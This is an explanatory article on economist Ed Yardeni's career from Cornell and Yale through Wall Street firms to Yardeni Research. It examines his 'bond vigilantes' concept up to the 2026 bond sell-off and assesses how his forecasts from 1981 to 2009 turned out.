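# Ed Yardeni: his career from Yale to Yardeni Research

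## What path did Ed Yardeni take from Yale through Wall Street?

Edward Yardeni, born in Haifa in 1950, is an American economist and investment strategist who runs Yardeni Research, a firm that sells forecasts and commentary to investors. A Wall Street economist forecasts growth, inflation and interest rates, while an investment strategist advises clients on how to divide their money among stocks, bonds and industries. Yardeni has done both jobs, and the press has quoted him since the early 1980s.

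Part of the reason is that he is good at naming things. In 1983 he called investors who sell government bonds to protest policy "bond vigilantes", and he says television networks still invite him on air whenever bond yields jump. (A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at its current price, so it rises when the price falls.) He later named the "Fed model" of stock valuation. He was also Wall Street's most vocal forecaster of a recession caused by the Year 2000 computer problem, but no such recession came.

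The account of Yardeni's career before 2007 comes mostly from one book, his *Predicting the Markets* (2018), a professional autobiography that his own company published. Some of its dates conflict with each other, and a few conflict with press reports from the time.

### Cornell and Yale

Yardeni entered Cornell University in 1968 as an engineering student but left engineering within the year because of a course in differential equations. He switched to government and economics and took a class on nuclear deterrence. In his honors thesis on Charles de Gaulle's foreign economic policy, he argued that hostility to American and British power had shaped de Gaulle's policies more than economic judgment had. After graduating in 1972, he went to Yale for a two-year master's degree in international relations. In Ritholtz's *Transcript* of a 2024 radio interview, he says that by the end of the program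 he had studied enough economics to need only one more year of study and a dissertation for a doctorate. He received his PhD in economics in 1976.

James Tobin, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1981, chaired Yardeni's doctoral committee. Tobin was a leading Keynesian, an economist who holds that total spending drives output and that government budgets can steer it. Yardeni found the mathematics difficult and studied from photocopied lecture notes that Janet Yellen, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, had taken as a student in Tobin's course some years earlier.

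Yardeni's dissertation applied Tobin's portfolio theory to companies. In that theory, people divide their wealth among cash, bonds and stocks according to each asset's return and risk, and when one return changes, they adjust the whole mix. Yardeni tested the idea with regressions, which are equations fitted to past data to measure how closely one quantity moves with others. The results confirmed the theory, and Tobin and the committee approved the first draft.

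The confirmation may have been weak. Yardeni recalls feeding punch cards into Yale's mainframe and trying different combinations of variables until the results were statistically significant. Anyone who tries enough combinations will find some that are significant by chance. He says he never ran another regression after leaving Yale.

Yardeni gives his dissertation's title as "A Portfolio Balance Model of Corporate Finance" and says he published it in The Journal of Finance in May 1978. The journal's *View All Issues* page lists the article in that issue as "A Portfolio-Balance Model of Corporate Working Capital", on pages 535 to 552. Working capital is a narrower subject than corporate finance, covering a company's cash, inventories and unpaid customer bills, minus its short-term debts. The article was the only academic one he ever published.

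### The Federal Reserve

Yardeni Research's *Biography* says that Yardeni held positions at the Federal Reserve Board of Governors and the US Treasury in Washington, but gives no dates or duties for either. According to Ritholtz's *Transcript* of an April 2018 interview, he spent a few months at the Board finishing his dissertation before he went to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which suggests he was at the Board in 1976 or shortly before. The Treasury post remains undated and undescribed, and Yardeni omits it when he lists his former employers to conference audiences.

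The New York job is much better documented. From July 1976 to December 1977, he was a staff economist in the bank's research department, where he tracked weekly deposit figures and wrote memos about Regulation Q, a Fed rule dating from 1933 that capped the interest banks could pay on deposits. The rule's creators blamed the bank failures of the early 1930s on competition for deposits. They thought banks that paid more for deposits earned less on each loan and made riskier loans to make up the difference.

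The cap mattered little while market interest rates stayed below it. In the 1960s and 1970s, however, inflation rose and the Fed at times pushed rates up to fight it. If the cap was 5 percent and a Treasury bill, a short-term loan to the government, paid 8 percent, savers took their money out of the bank and bought bills. Economists call this disintermediation. The bank then had less to lend and turned borrowers away, so home building, car sales and business investment fell. Higher rates therefore made loans both more expensive and harder to get. A 1980 law phased out most of the caps between 1981 and 1986.

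Yardeni found the work dull, but it taught him how savings and loan associations operated. These lenders, which took in savings and made mortgages, went into crisis in the following decade, and his knowledge of them proved useful. The work also helped him think about how Paul Volcker, then president of the New York Fed, would affect the economy after becoming Fed chairman in 1979.

### EF Hutton

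At Yardeni's job interview, the New York Fed's research director had called the bank a "halfway house for Wall Street economists". Yardeni's model was Henry Kaufman, the chief economist of the investment bank Salomon Brothers and the most closely watched bond forecaster at the time, who had also moved from the New York Fed to Wall Street. When a recruiter called about a job at the brokerage firm EF Hutton, Yardeni took it and started in January 1978.

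Hutton was on the sell side, the brokers and banks that supply research and trading to investors. Its customers included the buy side, the firms that manage investors' money. Yardeni began as a monetary economist, following the Fed and the credit markets, and wrote a monthly publication with the chief economist, Ed Syring. Another economist ran a large statistical model of the economy that Hutton rented from an outside firm, Data Resources. Syring left in early 1980 and Yardeni succeeded him. Yardeni says this made him the youngest chief economist at a major Wall Street firm. He canceled the model and had a simple spreadsheet built to replace it.

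In this post he had to form a view on nearly everything that moved bond prices and explain it quickly and plainly to a sales force and its clients. From the start of 1981 he wrote a weekly commentary. He worked closely with Greg Smith, Hutton's investment strategist, whose interest in stocks led Yardeni to look beyond the bond market. For a couple of years he also taught a course on financial markets at Columbia Business School.

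### The 1982 interest-rate proposal

Until October 1979, the Fed had steered the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. Volcker then switched the Fed to targeting the growth of the money supply and let the market set the funds rate. This approach came from the monetarists, who hold that money growth drives inflation. In 1981 the funds rate rose above 20 percent more than once, and a deep recession followed.

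Yardeni accepted the aim but raised a practical objection in his commentary of January 29, 1982: nobody could say which of the several measures of money the Fed ought to control. He proposed that the Fed target the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. It would hold the funds rate three percentage points above inflation, widening the gap if price pressures persisted and narrowing it if they eased. If inflation fell from 6 percent to 4 percent, for example, the funds rate would fall from 9 percent to 7 percent.

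A Hutton executive introduced Yardeni to Dan Quayle, then a first-term Republican senator from Indiana, who on March 16 offered a resolution promoting the idea. On July 27 Yardeni explained the plan to the Senate's Democrats, and their leader, Robert Byrd, prepared a bill to make the Fed give up monetarism. A separate House bill would have required the Fed to set monthly target ranges for short-term rates in line with past real rates.

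Yardeni suggests that he may have added slightly to the political pressure on the Fed to cut rates. His meeting with Democratic senators probably contributed little, because it came a week after Volcker told Congress on July 20 that lower rates were coming. Yardeni gives more weight to that summer's financial failures, including the collapse of Penn Square Bank in July and Mexico's announcement on August 12 that it could no longer service its debts.

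He also writes that he was thirty years early, since the Fed adopted an inflation target in 2012, but the two policies are less alike than he suggests. The Fed set a 2 percent inflation target, while his plan set the gap between the federal funds rate and inflation, with no goal for inflation itself. If inflation rose by two points under his rule, the funds rate would also rise by two points. The real cost of borrowing would not increase, so the rule would not slow the economy further until officials chose to widen the gap.

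### Prudential-Bache

Yardeni followed George Ball, Hutton's president, to Prudential-Bache Securities, a brokerage firm owned by the Prudential insurance company. Ball had left Hutton to run the firm and invited Yardeni and Smith to join him. Yardeni gives conflicting dates for the move. In one place he says that he stayed at Hutton until October 1982. In another he says that he arrived at Prudential-Bache ten months before August 1982, which would make it the autumn of 1981, and he dates Ball's departure to 1981.

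The other evidence favors October 1982. InvestmentNews' *Balls back on the Street, unscathed by old scandals* says Ball was at Hutton until 1982. Time's *Hope and Worry for Reaganomics*, which cites income figures for July 1982, still calls Yardeni the chief economist of E.F. Hutton. Investment Executive's *Prudential lures Yardeni from Deutsche Banc* says he had spent eight and a half years at Prudential when he left in 1991. In a well-known story, Yardeni says he and Smith turned bullish on stocks at Prudential-Bache on August 16, 1982, at the start of a long rise in the market, but by the October date he was still at Hutton then.

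As chief economist at Prudential-Bache, he wrote for individual investors as well as for institutions such as pension and mutual funds. He published the 1983 commentary on bond vigilantes there, and in March 1984 he began a series of longer papers, the *Topical Studies*, which numbered 68 by 2004. The first was about the trade deficit, and many of the later ones were about the aging of the baby boomers, his own generation.

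### CJ Lawrence and Deutsche Bank

Early in 1991, Jim Moltz, the chief executive of CJ Lawrence, called Yardeni. CJ Lawrence was a small research firm highly regarded by institutional investors, and its chief economist, Ed Hyman, was leaving to start his own company. Yardeni took Hyman's place on April 1. He says he was attracted by the chance to work only with institutions.

Yardeni does not mention that his old firm was also in trouble. Ball resigned that February, after the company forecast a loss of $250 million for 1990 and took a $200 million rescue from its parent, the Los Angeles Times' *Prudential-Bache Chief Resigns* (1991) reported. A week later the firm changed its name to Prudential Securities, a move that the Los Angeles Times' *Pru-Bache Changes Name* (1991) described as partly an effort to end talk of a sale. No source reports that this trouble pushed Yardeni out, but it is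 unlikely to have made staying more attractive.

At CJ Lawrence he supplied the economic outlook, and Moltz, who was also the strategist, turned it into advice on stocks. Yardeni's interests were shifting toward technology. *The High-Tech Revolution in the US of @* (Yardeni, 1995) is part of his work arguing that business spending on computers would make labor productivity, or output per hour worked, grow faster.

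That study's label, "CJL/DBS", reflects CJ Lawrence's absorption into Deutsche Bank. When Yardeni arrived, he told Ritholtz, CJ Lawrence already belonged to the British bank Morgan Grenfell, which belonged to Deutsche Bank. Regulation had kept Deutsche Bank out of parts of the American securities business, and it absorbed the firm as the rules loosened. During this transition, American Banker's *Wanted* named Yardeni's employer as C. J. Lawrence/Deutsche Bank Securities. The old name eventually disappeared, but Yardeni kept the same office throughout.

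He then became strategist as well as economist. Moltz, the previous strategist, had left to join Hyman, and Moltz's successor, Tom Galvin, had gone to the buy side. Yardeni offered to do both jobs, arguing that a strategist had to understand the economy to be well informed. His work now included judging whether stocks were cheap or expensive. Strategists commonly do this by comparing prices with forward earnings, the profits that analysts expect companies to make over the next twelve months.

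Yardeni dates the offer to April 1999, but he also says that Moltz left during 1999 and that Galvin served for two years in between, which cannot all be right. The April date is also in doubt because, according to an undated notice in American Banker, a unit called Deutsche Banc Alex. Brown named him to the new position of chief US investment strategist, and Deutsche Bank did not own Alex. Brown until June 1999. The same notice lists Peter Hooper as chief US economist, so if Yardeni held both jobs, it was probably not for long.

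### Prudential again, then Oak Associates

Prudential rehired him as chief investment strategist, starting April 22, 2002. The post had opened when Greg Smith left, and Yardeni says the offer was very good. His job was to set the firm's recommended asset allocation (the split of a client's portfolio among stocks, bonds and cash) and to devise strategies for private and institutional clients. In January 2003, he raised the recommended share of stocks from 65 to 70 percent. Much of his research in these years was about China's effect on the world economy.

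He stayed a little over two years. In August 2004 Jim Oelschlager, the founder of Oak Associates, a money manager in Akron, Ohio, with more than $8 billion under management, asked him to become its chief investment strategist. He started in September, in his first job on the buy side. At the time he said that strategists eventually want to find out whether they are as good as they think they are, and that only a track record at a buy-side firm could show it, according to The New York Sun's *Prudential Financial’s Yardeni Joins Oak Associates as Chief Strategist*. Twenty years later he told Ritholtz that he had been getting stale and that lawyers were taking over, to the point where an analyst needed approval to visit his own firm's trading desk. Prudential was also shrinking. It had sold its retail brokerage business in 2003 and, as The New York Sun noted, had dismissed 27 people from its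 institutional stock business that July.

Oak was known for technology stocks, and Yardeni recommended holding more in materials, energy and industrial companies, which he expected to gain from China's growth. He flew to Akron most weeks from his home on Long Island. The job was an inconclusive test of his skill because Oelschlager ran the firm's main fund himself, and Yardeni's account of his time there gives no returns for his own advice. He left at the end of 2006, two years into a three-year agreement. Oelschlager had let him keep his staff and go on writing for his old Wall Street clients, many of whom were now paying subscribers. Yardeni opened Yardeni Research on January 1, 2007.

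## What did he mean by "bond vigilantes", and do they discipline governments?

Yardeni's best-known phrase comes from his weekly Prudential-Bache commentary of July 27, 1983, titled "Bond Investors Are the Economy's Bond Vigilantes". He argued that if the government and the Federal Reserve would not regulate the economy, bond investors would: "The economy will be run by vigilantes in the credit markets."

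Inflation had fallen from above 14 percent in the spring of 1980 to under 3 percent. Yet the yield on the 10-year Treasury bond, the usual benchmark for US government borrowing, had started rising again and stood above 11 percent. Investors who had lost money to inflation in the 1970s wanted yields well above the current inflation rate in case it rose again.

### How selling bonds can change policy

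A bond pays fixed sums, and inflation reduces what they will buy. Investors who expect more inflation, perhaps because they think large government deficits will cause it, will therefore pay less for the bond.

A 10-year government bond that pays $50 a year and repays $1,000 at the end yields 5 percent when its price is $1,000. If investors demand 6 percent instead, the price falls to about $926. The $50 payments then give the buyer about 5.4 percent a year, and the $74 gain when the government repays the $1,000 makes up the rest.

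The government still pays only $50 a year on the old bond, but it now has to offer about $60 a year on each new $1,000 it borrows, including money it borrows to repay old bonds as they fall due. Other borrowers pay more too. Revell (2026), in *Bond yields are hovering near multi-year highs*, lists mortgages, car loans, credit cards and student loans among the debts that become more expensive when the 10-year yield rises.

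Expensive loans may slow the economy until inflation eases and yields fall again, without any change in policy. Alternatively, the government may cut its deficit or drop the plan that alarmed investors. Yardeni's 1983 commentary was mostly about the slowdown, since it explained how rising yields had twice held back the economy in the early 1980s. People now use "bond vigilantes" mostly when they talk about pressure on governments, which is harder to demonstrate.

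### The yield and nominal GDP growth

Yardeni's Bond Vigilantes Model compares the 10-year yield with nominal GDP growth, which is the growth in economic output before adjusting for inflation. The two are likely to stay fairly close because fast nominal growth usually comes with high inflation, for which lenders want compensation, or with strong demand for loans. Yardeni finds that the yield has fluctuated around nominal growth since 1953, though the two rarely match. When they diverge, he looks for an explanation.

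| Period | 10-year yield against nominal GDP growth | Yardeni's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s to 1970s | Mostly below | Investors underestimated inflation |
| 1980s | Mostly above | Investors had become wary of inflation, just as it was falling |
| 1990s | Gap narrowed, then moved around zero | Lower inflation left investors less to guard against |
| 2000s | Mostly below | The Fed kept short-term rates too low, and savings were plentiful worldwide |
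| 2010s | Below | The Fed held short-term rates near zero and bought bonds |

By this account, the vigilantes did a poor job of checking inflation. In the 1970s, when it most needed checking, investors accepted yields below nominal growth, and they became strict only after inflation had begun to fall. Yardeni also acknowledges that much else helped bring inflation down in the 1980s, including Volcker's high interest rates and a 71 percent fall in the price of oil by July 1986.

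The model cannot separate these causes. It also sets no limit on how far apart the two lines may drift, or for how long, so no gap could prove it wrong. Yardeni says explaining the gaps has sometimes helped him spot turning points. That is a reasonable use for a chart, but the chart does not show that bond investors control the economy.

Bond yields and nominal GDP growth also matter to a government because interest adds to its debt, while growth enlarges the economy that supports it, as the economist Brigitte Granville explains in a March 2025 exchange of views published by Project Syndicate (2025). Suppose the debt equals one year's GDP, the government pays 6 percent interest and nominal GDP grows by 4 percent. The debt then rises by about two percentage points of GDP a year, unless the government collects about 2 percent of GDP more in revenue than it spends on everything except interest.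 A yield above nominal growth therefore puts pressure on a government, but slowly, because the higher rate applies only to new borrowing.

### The Clinton years

Yardeni calls Bill Clinton's presidency, from 1993 to 2001, the vigilantes' heyday. Clinton's political adviser James Carville said early in 1993 that he would like to be reincarnated as the bond market, because "you can intimidate everybody." The 10-year yield rose from 5.19 percent in mid-October 1993 to 8.05 percent in early November 1994, which Yardeni attributes to concern about federal spending. He says the administration and Congress then tried to reduce the deficit, with some guidance from Robert Rubin, Clinton's assistant for economic policy. By October 5, 1998, the yield had fallen to 4.16 percent.

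The dates do not fit this account well. Congress passed Clinton's main deficit-reduction law in August 1993, two months before the sell-off began, and the deficit shrank during 1994. The Fed also raised the federal funds rate from 3 percent to 4.75 percent between February and August 1994, which was likely to push up bond yields whatever investors thought of the budget.

A better argument is that Clinton cut the deficit because he feared what bond investors might do. Yardeni makes this argument in the Project Syndicate exchange, writing that Clinton's advisers warned him to keep the budget under control or face the vigilantes' wrath. J. Bradford DeLong, an economist who served in Clinton's Treasury, agrees that the administration always had bond investors in mind and thinks this helped its economic policy succeed.

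But in that exchange Yardeni also says the vigilantes were "less important" in the 1990s than in the 1980s, which seems to conflict with calling the 1990s their heyday. Both statements could be true, since an effective threat need not be carried out. But if a sell-off and a calm market both count as evidence of the vigilantes' power, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

### When a central bank buys the bonds

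Investors selling large amounts of bonds normally have to accept a lower price, unless a central bank is buying. The Fed bought bonds under a series of programs between November 2008 and October 2014, often in large amounts and on a predictable schedule, and kept its short-term rate near zero until late 2015. Yardeni concedes that these policies "effectively buried" the vigilantes, since betting against so large a buyer was likely to lose money.

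Granville objects more generally that a major economy that borrows in its own currency can cap its bond yields by creating money, and that eurozone countries have relied on the European Central Bank to do this for them since 2012. She expects bond vigilantes to be only an occasional problem, even for smaller countries, and thinks falling share prices may restrain governments more effectively.

The objection is strongest when inflation is low, as it was in the 2010s. If investors sell bonds because they fear inflation, a central bank that creates money to buy those bonds may confirm their fear.

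### The San Francisco Fed study

Yardeni writes in his autobiography that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco tested his concept empirically. He is referring to *Bond Vigilantes and Inflation* (Rose and Spiegel, 2015), which uses his phrase without citing him. The paper addresses a different question, whether inflation is lower in countries that have a market for long-term government bonds than in countries that don't.

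Rose and Spiegel studied 32 countries whose central banks had adopted an inflation target, using annual data from 1991 to 2012. The United States was not among them. They counted a country as having a bond market if investors traded government bonds that ran for at least ten years, were in the country's own currency and had no protection against inflation. They in effect compared the change in inflation after such a market opened with changes in other countries over the same years, allowing for differences in income, population, trade, growth and democracy.

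Consumer price inflation was 2.9 percentage points lower with a bond market than without one. The difference was 4.4 points on a broader measure that covers the prices of everything the economy produces. Bonds indexed to inflation or issued in a foreign currency had no clear effect. This fits the paper's idea that the pressure for low inflation comes from people whose savings would lose value under inflation.

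Only 14 of the countries opened a bond market while they had an inflation target, and in those countries inflation seems to have started falling about a year before the market opened. Governments may therefore open bond markets when inflation is already coming under control. Rose and Spiegel tried several methods to rule this out and still found that bond markets lowered inflation, though some estimates were imprecise. They found no such benefit in countries without an inflation target.

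Their explanation also differs from Yardeni's. In their model, rich households hold bonds and poor households hold cash. The government is tempted to let inflation shrink the real value of its debt, and the bondholders pay for lobbying to stop it. The outcome depends on *v*, the weight the government gives to the lobby's money relative to the wealth of the typical voter. In a country with *N* households, a bond market lowers inflation when *v* × *N* is at least 1, so even a small *v* is enough because *N* is large.

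In Rose and Spiegel's account, bondholders influence governments by lobbying, whereas Yardeni's vigilantes do it by selling bonds. The study did not examine sell-offs, so it cannot show whether they work. Rose and Spiegel report in an endnote that they found no effect on budget deficits or government debt. Their study gives some support to the view that bondholders help keep inflation down, but none to the claim that they make governments borrow less.

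### Why investors sell

Yardeni grants that bond investors have no plan to regulate anything and act only in what they take to be their own financial interest. His argument does not depend on their having one, because a higher yield costs the borrower the same whatever the seller's motive. But a rise in yields is hard to interpret, since investors also sell for reasons that have little to do with policy.

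In 2022, British Prime Minister Liz Truss's government announced about $50 billion of tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Bond prices plunged, and Truss was out after 45 days in office. In the Project Syndicate exchange, DeLong treats this as the bond market punishing a reckless budget. Paola Subacchi, another economist in the exchange, agrees that investors were worried about the borrowing but points to the pension funds. They had used British government bonds to hedge their long-term obligations, and when prices dropped they had to put up more collateral. To raise it they sold bonds, which pushed prices down further. The budget probably set off the crisis, but this forced selling made it more severe.

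DeLong thinks the pressure is constant for most governments but much weaker for the few whose debt investors around the world treat as a safe place to keep money, above all the United States. He warns that even these governments could lose that status quickly.

Desmond Lachman, also writing for Project Syndicate, thought the United States was already in danger. The 10-year yield had risen by about one percentage point since September 2024, while the Fed had cut its own rate by the same amount. He blamed the deficits that investors expected from President Donald Trump's tax cuts. Granville attributed higher interest rates to demand for money to invest in productive projects. Yardeni wrote that the vigilantes were "biding their time" and might undermine Trump's plans, including an extension of the 2017 tax cuts, if spending cuts fell short.

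### The tariff retreat of April 2025

The next clash came in early April 2025, when Trump announced steep tariffs on imports and share prices fell. His advisers pointed to falling oil prices and bond yields as good news for ordinary Americans. Then the 10-year yield jumped from below 4 percent on Friday, April 4, to nearly 4.34 percent the following Wednesday. That day Trump cut most of the new tariffs to 10 percent for at least 90 days, but raised those on China.

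Trump said he had been watching the bond market and had seen people "getting a little queasy", according to *Bond Vigilantes Hit Another Homerun*, a piece in Yardeni's newsletter, Yardeni QuickTakes. This is unusually direct evidence, because the person who changed the policy mentioned the bond market himself. The bond market was not the only influence, since Trump had also listened to an interview in which Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan, said that a recession was likely.

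The newsletter then called the vigilantes the only "1.000 hitters in history", at least in US markets, meaning that they had never failed. That claim leaves out the 1970s and the 2010s, and later events did not support it. Congress extended the 2017 tax cuts in July 2025, but the 10-year yield ended the year at about 4.2 percent, lower than on the day of the tariff retreat.

### The sell-off of 2026

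Yields rose sharply in 2026, and the Treasury tried to hold them down. On August 19 it doubled its purchases of its own long-term bonds to $4 billion per operation. In *The Latest Pitch of America's Top Bond Salesman* (2026), Yardeni compared the effort to Operation Twist, in which the Fed sold short-term government debt and bought long-term bonds. The 2011 version lowered the 10-year yield by an estimated 0.15 to 0.25 percentage points.

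On September 9, the Treasury announced a $6 billion purchase. The yield was 4.85 percent, and Yardeni wrote in *Bessent Tells Bond Vigilantes* (2026) that he still expected it to stay between 4 and 5 percent. He thought Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent might be overreacting. A day later, in *Bond Vigilantes Dare Bessent To Use His Bazooka* (2026), he called $6 billion little more than a rounding error in a $31.8 trillion market.

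His range held for about two weeks. The yield reached 5.22 percent on September 25 and 5.342 percent on October 1, its highest since early 2002, according to Reuters' *10 year US Treasury yield hits highest since 2002* (2026). Bessent had told Congress in mid-September that the rise could have been worse without the Treasury's intervention, according to Ruberry's *US 10-year yield hits highest level since 2007* (2026). By December 4 the yield had eased to 5.02 percent, and investors expected the Fed to raise its rate the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

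Yardeni offered several explanations as the yield climbed. In August he mentioned deficits and heavy borrowing to build AI data centers. In *US MARKETS CALL* (2026), published on September 26, he suspected computer programs that trade on news headlines. He also suspected that investors were selling foreign assets they had bought with cheap yen loans.

On October 4, in *GLOBAL MARKET CALL* (2026), he wrote that the vigilantes had "gone wild worldwide" but attributed the rise in yields mostly to economic growth. If growth was the main cause, most of the sellers were not reacting to bad policy, so they were not vigilantes in his 1983 sense. He also noted that expected inflation had barely changed and that nearly all of the year's rise was in real yields. Strong growth can raise real yields, but so can heavy government borrowing, so these figures do not show which was responsible. The economist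 Menzie Chinn put more of the blame on policy in *Bond Yields* (2026), pointing to a massive tax cut, an open-ended war, mass deportation and tariffs.

Yardeni made an exception for countries with the weakest public finances, France above all. In early October the French government presented a 2027 budget that froze public-sector pay and most pensions to limit the deficit to 5 percent of GDP. The budget did not reassure investors, and the gap between French and German 10-year yields widened to its largest since the eurozone debt crisis of 2012. France cannot create euros on its own to buy its bonds. The US Treasury's purchases, by contrast, required no cut in spending. Yardeni expected the Treasury to pay for any larger program by issuing short-term debt, which would change the kind of debt it owed but leave the total about the same.

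## How did his best-known forecasts of 1981 to 2009 turn out?

### Falling inflation and "hat-size" yields

Two years before he wrote about bond vigilantes, Yardeni forecast that inflation was about to fall and that bond yields would eventually drop by more than half. He titled his June 1981 commentary for EF Hutton "Well on the Road to Disinflation" (disinflation is a slowing of inflation). Consumer prices had risen 9.6 percent over the previous year.

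His reasoning came partly from his work at the New York Fed on bank deposits. He expected Volcker to raise interest rates as far as necessary, which would drain deposits from banks and cause a recession. The recession would lower inflation, the Fed would cut rates, and bond yields would fall. He also expected President Ronald Reagan, who had taken office that January, to support Volcker.

On September 30, 1981, the 10-year Treasury yield hit a record 15.84 percent. On a trip to Houston that fall, Yardeni told the bond investor Van Hoisington that he expected the yield to drop to 7 percent by the mid-1980s. Hoisington agreed and talked about "hat-size" yields, because American hat sizes run to about 7 or 8. Yardeni borrowed the phrase. Henry Kaufman, the forecaster Yardeni had modeled himself on, was still bearish on bonds.

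The yield reached 6.95 percent on August 29, 1986, and inflation was down to 1.1 percent that December. Before that, the yield had climbed from about 10 percent in May 1983 to almost 14 percent a year later, so anyone who bought bonds at the start of that climb lost money for a while. Some of the final drop in inflation came from a plunge in the price of oil, which was not part of his 1981 argument. But the recession and the rate cuts came much as he had described. The source for the 7 percent target is Yardeni's memory of a private conversation, though Barron's also credited him with it in 2001.

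### The 1987 crash

Yardeni did not foresee the crash of October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. He and Greg Smith spent much of that day telling Prudential-Bache's sales force that a long decline was unlikely. In a 2018 article, Yardeni says he saw a buying opportunity because the outlook for company profits was still good.

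Two days later, an investment banker at the firm persuaded him that Congress had set off the crash. The House Ways and Means Committee had voted the week before to limit the tax deduction for interest on money borrowed to take over companies. Hopes of takeovers had been pushing up share prices, and traders who had bet on takeovers sold quickly. Yardeni made this case in The Wall Street Journal on October 28 and asked the committee to drop the plan, which it did in December.

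If a tax proposal had caused the crash, stocks could recover once the proposal was gone. A 1989 article in the Journal of Financial Economics supported him, finding that the plan contributed to the fall of more than 10 percent on October 14 to 16 and arguably triggered the crash that followed. Other accounts put more weight on "portfolio insurance", computer programs that sold stock futures as prices fell, which pushed prices lower still. The two explanations are compatible, since the tax plan could have started the selling and portfolio insurance could have made it worse. No recession followed, and the Dow ended 1987 up 2.3 percent.

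### The Dow at 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000

At the start of 1988, Yardeni forecast that the Dow would rise from 1,939 to 5,000 by 1993. A study that June added a forecast that the 10-year yield would fall to 5 percent. He expected low inflation to bring yields down, deregulation and cost cutting to raise profits, and the baby boomers to save more and put the money into stocks. The boomers did buy stocks, but the saving rate fell from 9.0 to 4.4 percent during the 1990s, probably because rising share prices made people feel rich enough to spend.

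On January 6, 1994, when the Dow had reached only 3,803, Yardeni moved both targets to 1995 under the slogan "5, 5 by '95", according to Yardeni (2018), in *The Bond Vigilantes*, an excerpt from his autobiography. Another chapter implies that he moved them around 1991, which would have made the change an early correction rather than a replacement for a forecast that had already failed.

The Dow first closed above 5,000 on November 21, 1995, at 5,023.55, according to Emory University's *This Day in Business History*. The yield did not reach 5 percent until September 1998.

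Yardeni doubled his target for the Dow to 10,000 in *10,000 In 2000* (Yardeni, 1995), published on November 6, two weeks before the index passed 5,000. Many economists had thought that the end of the Cold War would raise inflation and interest rates, because millions of new consumers would compete for goods and their countries would compete for capital. Drawing on Adam Smith, Yardeni expected the opposite, because a bigger market attracts more producers, who have to cut costs to win customers. He thought American companies would adapt best because American workers were more willing to move and change jobs than European or Japanese workers.

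The Dow passed 10,000 on March 29, 1999, slightly ahead of schedule. The study's other forecasts were less accurate. It predicted near-zero inflation within a year and a 5 percent yield by the end of 1996, but consumer prices rose about 3 percent that year. The investor John Templeton had named the same target before Yardeni, forecasting in February 1989, when the Dow was at 2,200, that it would reach 10,000 by 2000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *What a Y2K 10K Dow Means*.

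In February 1997, in *Populist Capitalism And Other Wildly Bullish Themes* (Yardeni, 1997), he added a forecast that the Dow would reach 15,000 by 2005. He calculated that if stocks kept the same price relative to earnings, profits would have to rise 42 percent by 2000 and another 50 percent by 2005. Those are the same percentage gains he was predicting for the Dow, so the calculation gives no reason to expect the forecast to come true. His reasons were near-zero inflation through 2005, lower interest costs for companies and the growth of business on the internet.

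This forecast failed. The Dow peaked at 11,723 in January 2000, was below 11,000 at the end of 2005, and did not close above 15,000 until May 2013, more than seven years late.

### Cheap computers and productivity

Computers were another reason for Yardeni's optimism about inflation in the 1990s. When labor productivity grows faster, companies can pay higher wages without raising prices, so unemployment can fall further before inflation picks up. But productivity grew only 1.5 percent a year from 1974 to 1995, even as companies bought more and more computers.

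In January 1993 he predicted that the personal computer would lift productivity growth well above its pace in the 1970s and 1980s, and his 1995 study of the "High-Tech Revolution" explained how. In 1982, $100 bought enough computing power for a million instructions per second, and by 1995 it bought enough for an estimated 30 million. Prices kept falling despite strong demand because each new chip made the last one less valuable, so manufacturers had to sell quickly before the next arrived.

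Cheap computing made information cheap, and companies could use that information in place of workers, buildings and inventory. An insurer could scan its paper files and do without the warehouse and its staff. A carmaker could use computers to order parts as needed and keep fewer in stock. Yardeni also expected the baby boomers to become more productive as they gained experience.

Stephen Roach, the chief economist of Morgan Stanley Dean Witter, doubted the productivity gains. In a 1998 article that Yardeni quotes, he argued that laptops and cell phones let people work hours at home and in airports that the official figures missed. If an office produces 10 percent more because its staff work 10 percent more unrecorded hours, measured productivity rises even though true productivity is unchanged. Government researchers led by Marilyn Manser compared the official hours with a series they built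 from surveys of employees and found that any bias was trivial. In 2004 Roach told Barron's that he had got "cold feet" and missed the productivity boom.

By then the official figures had moved closer to Yardeni's view. In November 1999 the government raised its estimate of productivity growth for 1995 to 1998 from 1.9 to 2.6 percent a year. Productivity growth for 1996 to 2000 averaged 2.9 percent a year, almost double the earlier rate.

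Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, had a more damaging objection. After adjusting for the economic boom, he found that nearly all the improvement was in the technology sector. Companies had become much better at making computers, but the insurers and carmakers in Yardeni's examples had gained little from using them. Some gains outside technology may have gone unmeasured, however. In December 2000 the Commerce Department replied to other critics, who thought its price indexes overstated computer output. It pointed out that its measures of output in education and some financial services assumed no productivity growth, so gains there could not show up. A new measure for banking did show some gains.

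Output per hour still grew about 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2003, despite a recession, so the boom was probably not the only cause. But growth later slowed to 0.7 percent a year in the five years to the end of 2016, even though computing power was still getting cheaper, so cheap computers can't be the whole explanation either. Yardeni was right that productivity growth would speed up, which few economists expected, but his explanation was at best incomplete.

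His advice on technology stocks worked well both before they rose and before they fell. He recommended them in March 1995, when they made up 9.2 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Five years later, their share had risen to 32.9 percent. In November 1999 he wrote that their prices reflected implausibly high expectations for earnings growth, and from March 2000 to October 2002 the stocks fell 82 percent.

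### The Fed model

The Fed model was supposed to show when the stock market as a whole had become too expensive. It came from a report that the Fed sent to Congress on July 22, 1997. One paragraph and one chart, on page 24 of 25, compared the S&P 500's ratio of forward earnings to price with the 10-year Treasury yield. The two had often moved together.

Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, had worried publicly about "irrational exuberance" in the stock market the previous December. Yardeni (1997) guessed that he had asked his staff for a way to measure it. Yardeni turned the comparison into a rule and gave it the Fed's name, though the Fed never endorsed it:

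fair price = forward earnings ÷ 10-year Treasury yield

Suppose forward earnings are $50. If the bond yields 6 percent, the fair price is $50 ÷ 0.06, or about $833, which is 16.7 times earnings. If it yields 4 percent, the fair price is $1,250, or 25 times earnings. The idea is that investors choose between stocks and bonds. Someone who pays $833 for $50 of yearly profit earns 6 percent, the same as on the bond.

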